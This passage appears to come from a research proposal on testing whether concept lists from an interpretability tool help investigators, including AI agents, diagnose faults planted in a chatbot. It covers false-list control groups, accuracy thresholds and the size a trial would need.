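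Including a group with false lists lets the experimenter calculate how accurate a tool must be before it helps. Suppose investigators diagnose 40% of the faults without a list, 70% with a correct list and 30% with a false one. With a tool that gives a correct list with probability q, they would diagnose 70q + 30(1 − q) percent of the faults, which exceeds 40% when q is above 0.25. If false lists reduced success to 10%, the tool would have to be right more than half the time. This calculation assumes that the tool's error rate doesn't affect how investigators respond to its lists, but in practice they would probably learn to ignore an unreliable tool.

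If investigators given false lists do as well as those given correct lists, the benefit doesn't come from localization. Any list of plausible concepts might have given them ideas.

The trial needs to be much larger than Parnin and Orso's. It would need about 100 independent investigations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 60%. Repeated runs on the same chatbot aren't independent, so the 16 planted faults might be too few, even with many investigators.

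AI agents make a trial of this size affordable. The researchers should use the strongest agent available, since a stronger one might make more use of the tools. They should then repeat the trial on a smaller scale with people, because a false list that an agent follows for an entire investigation might delay a person by only a few minutes.
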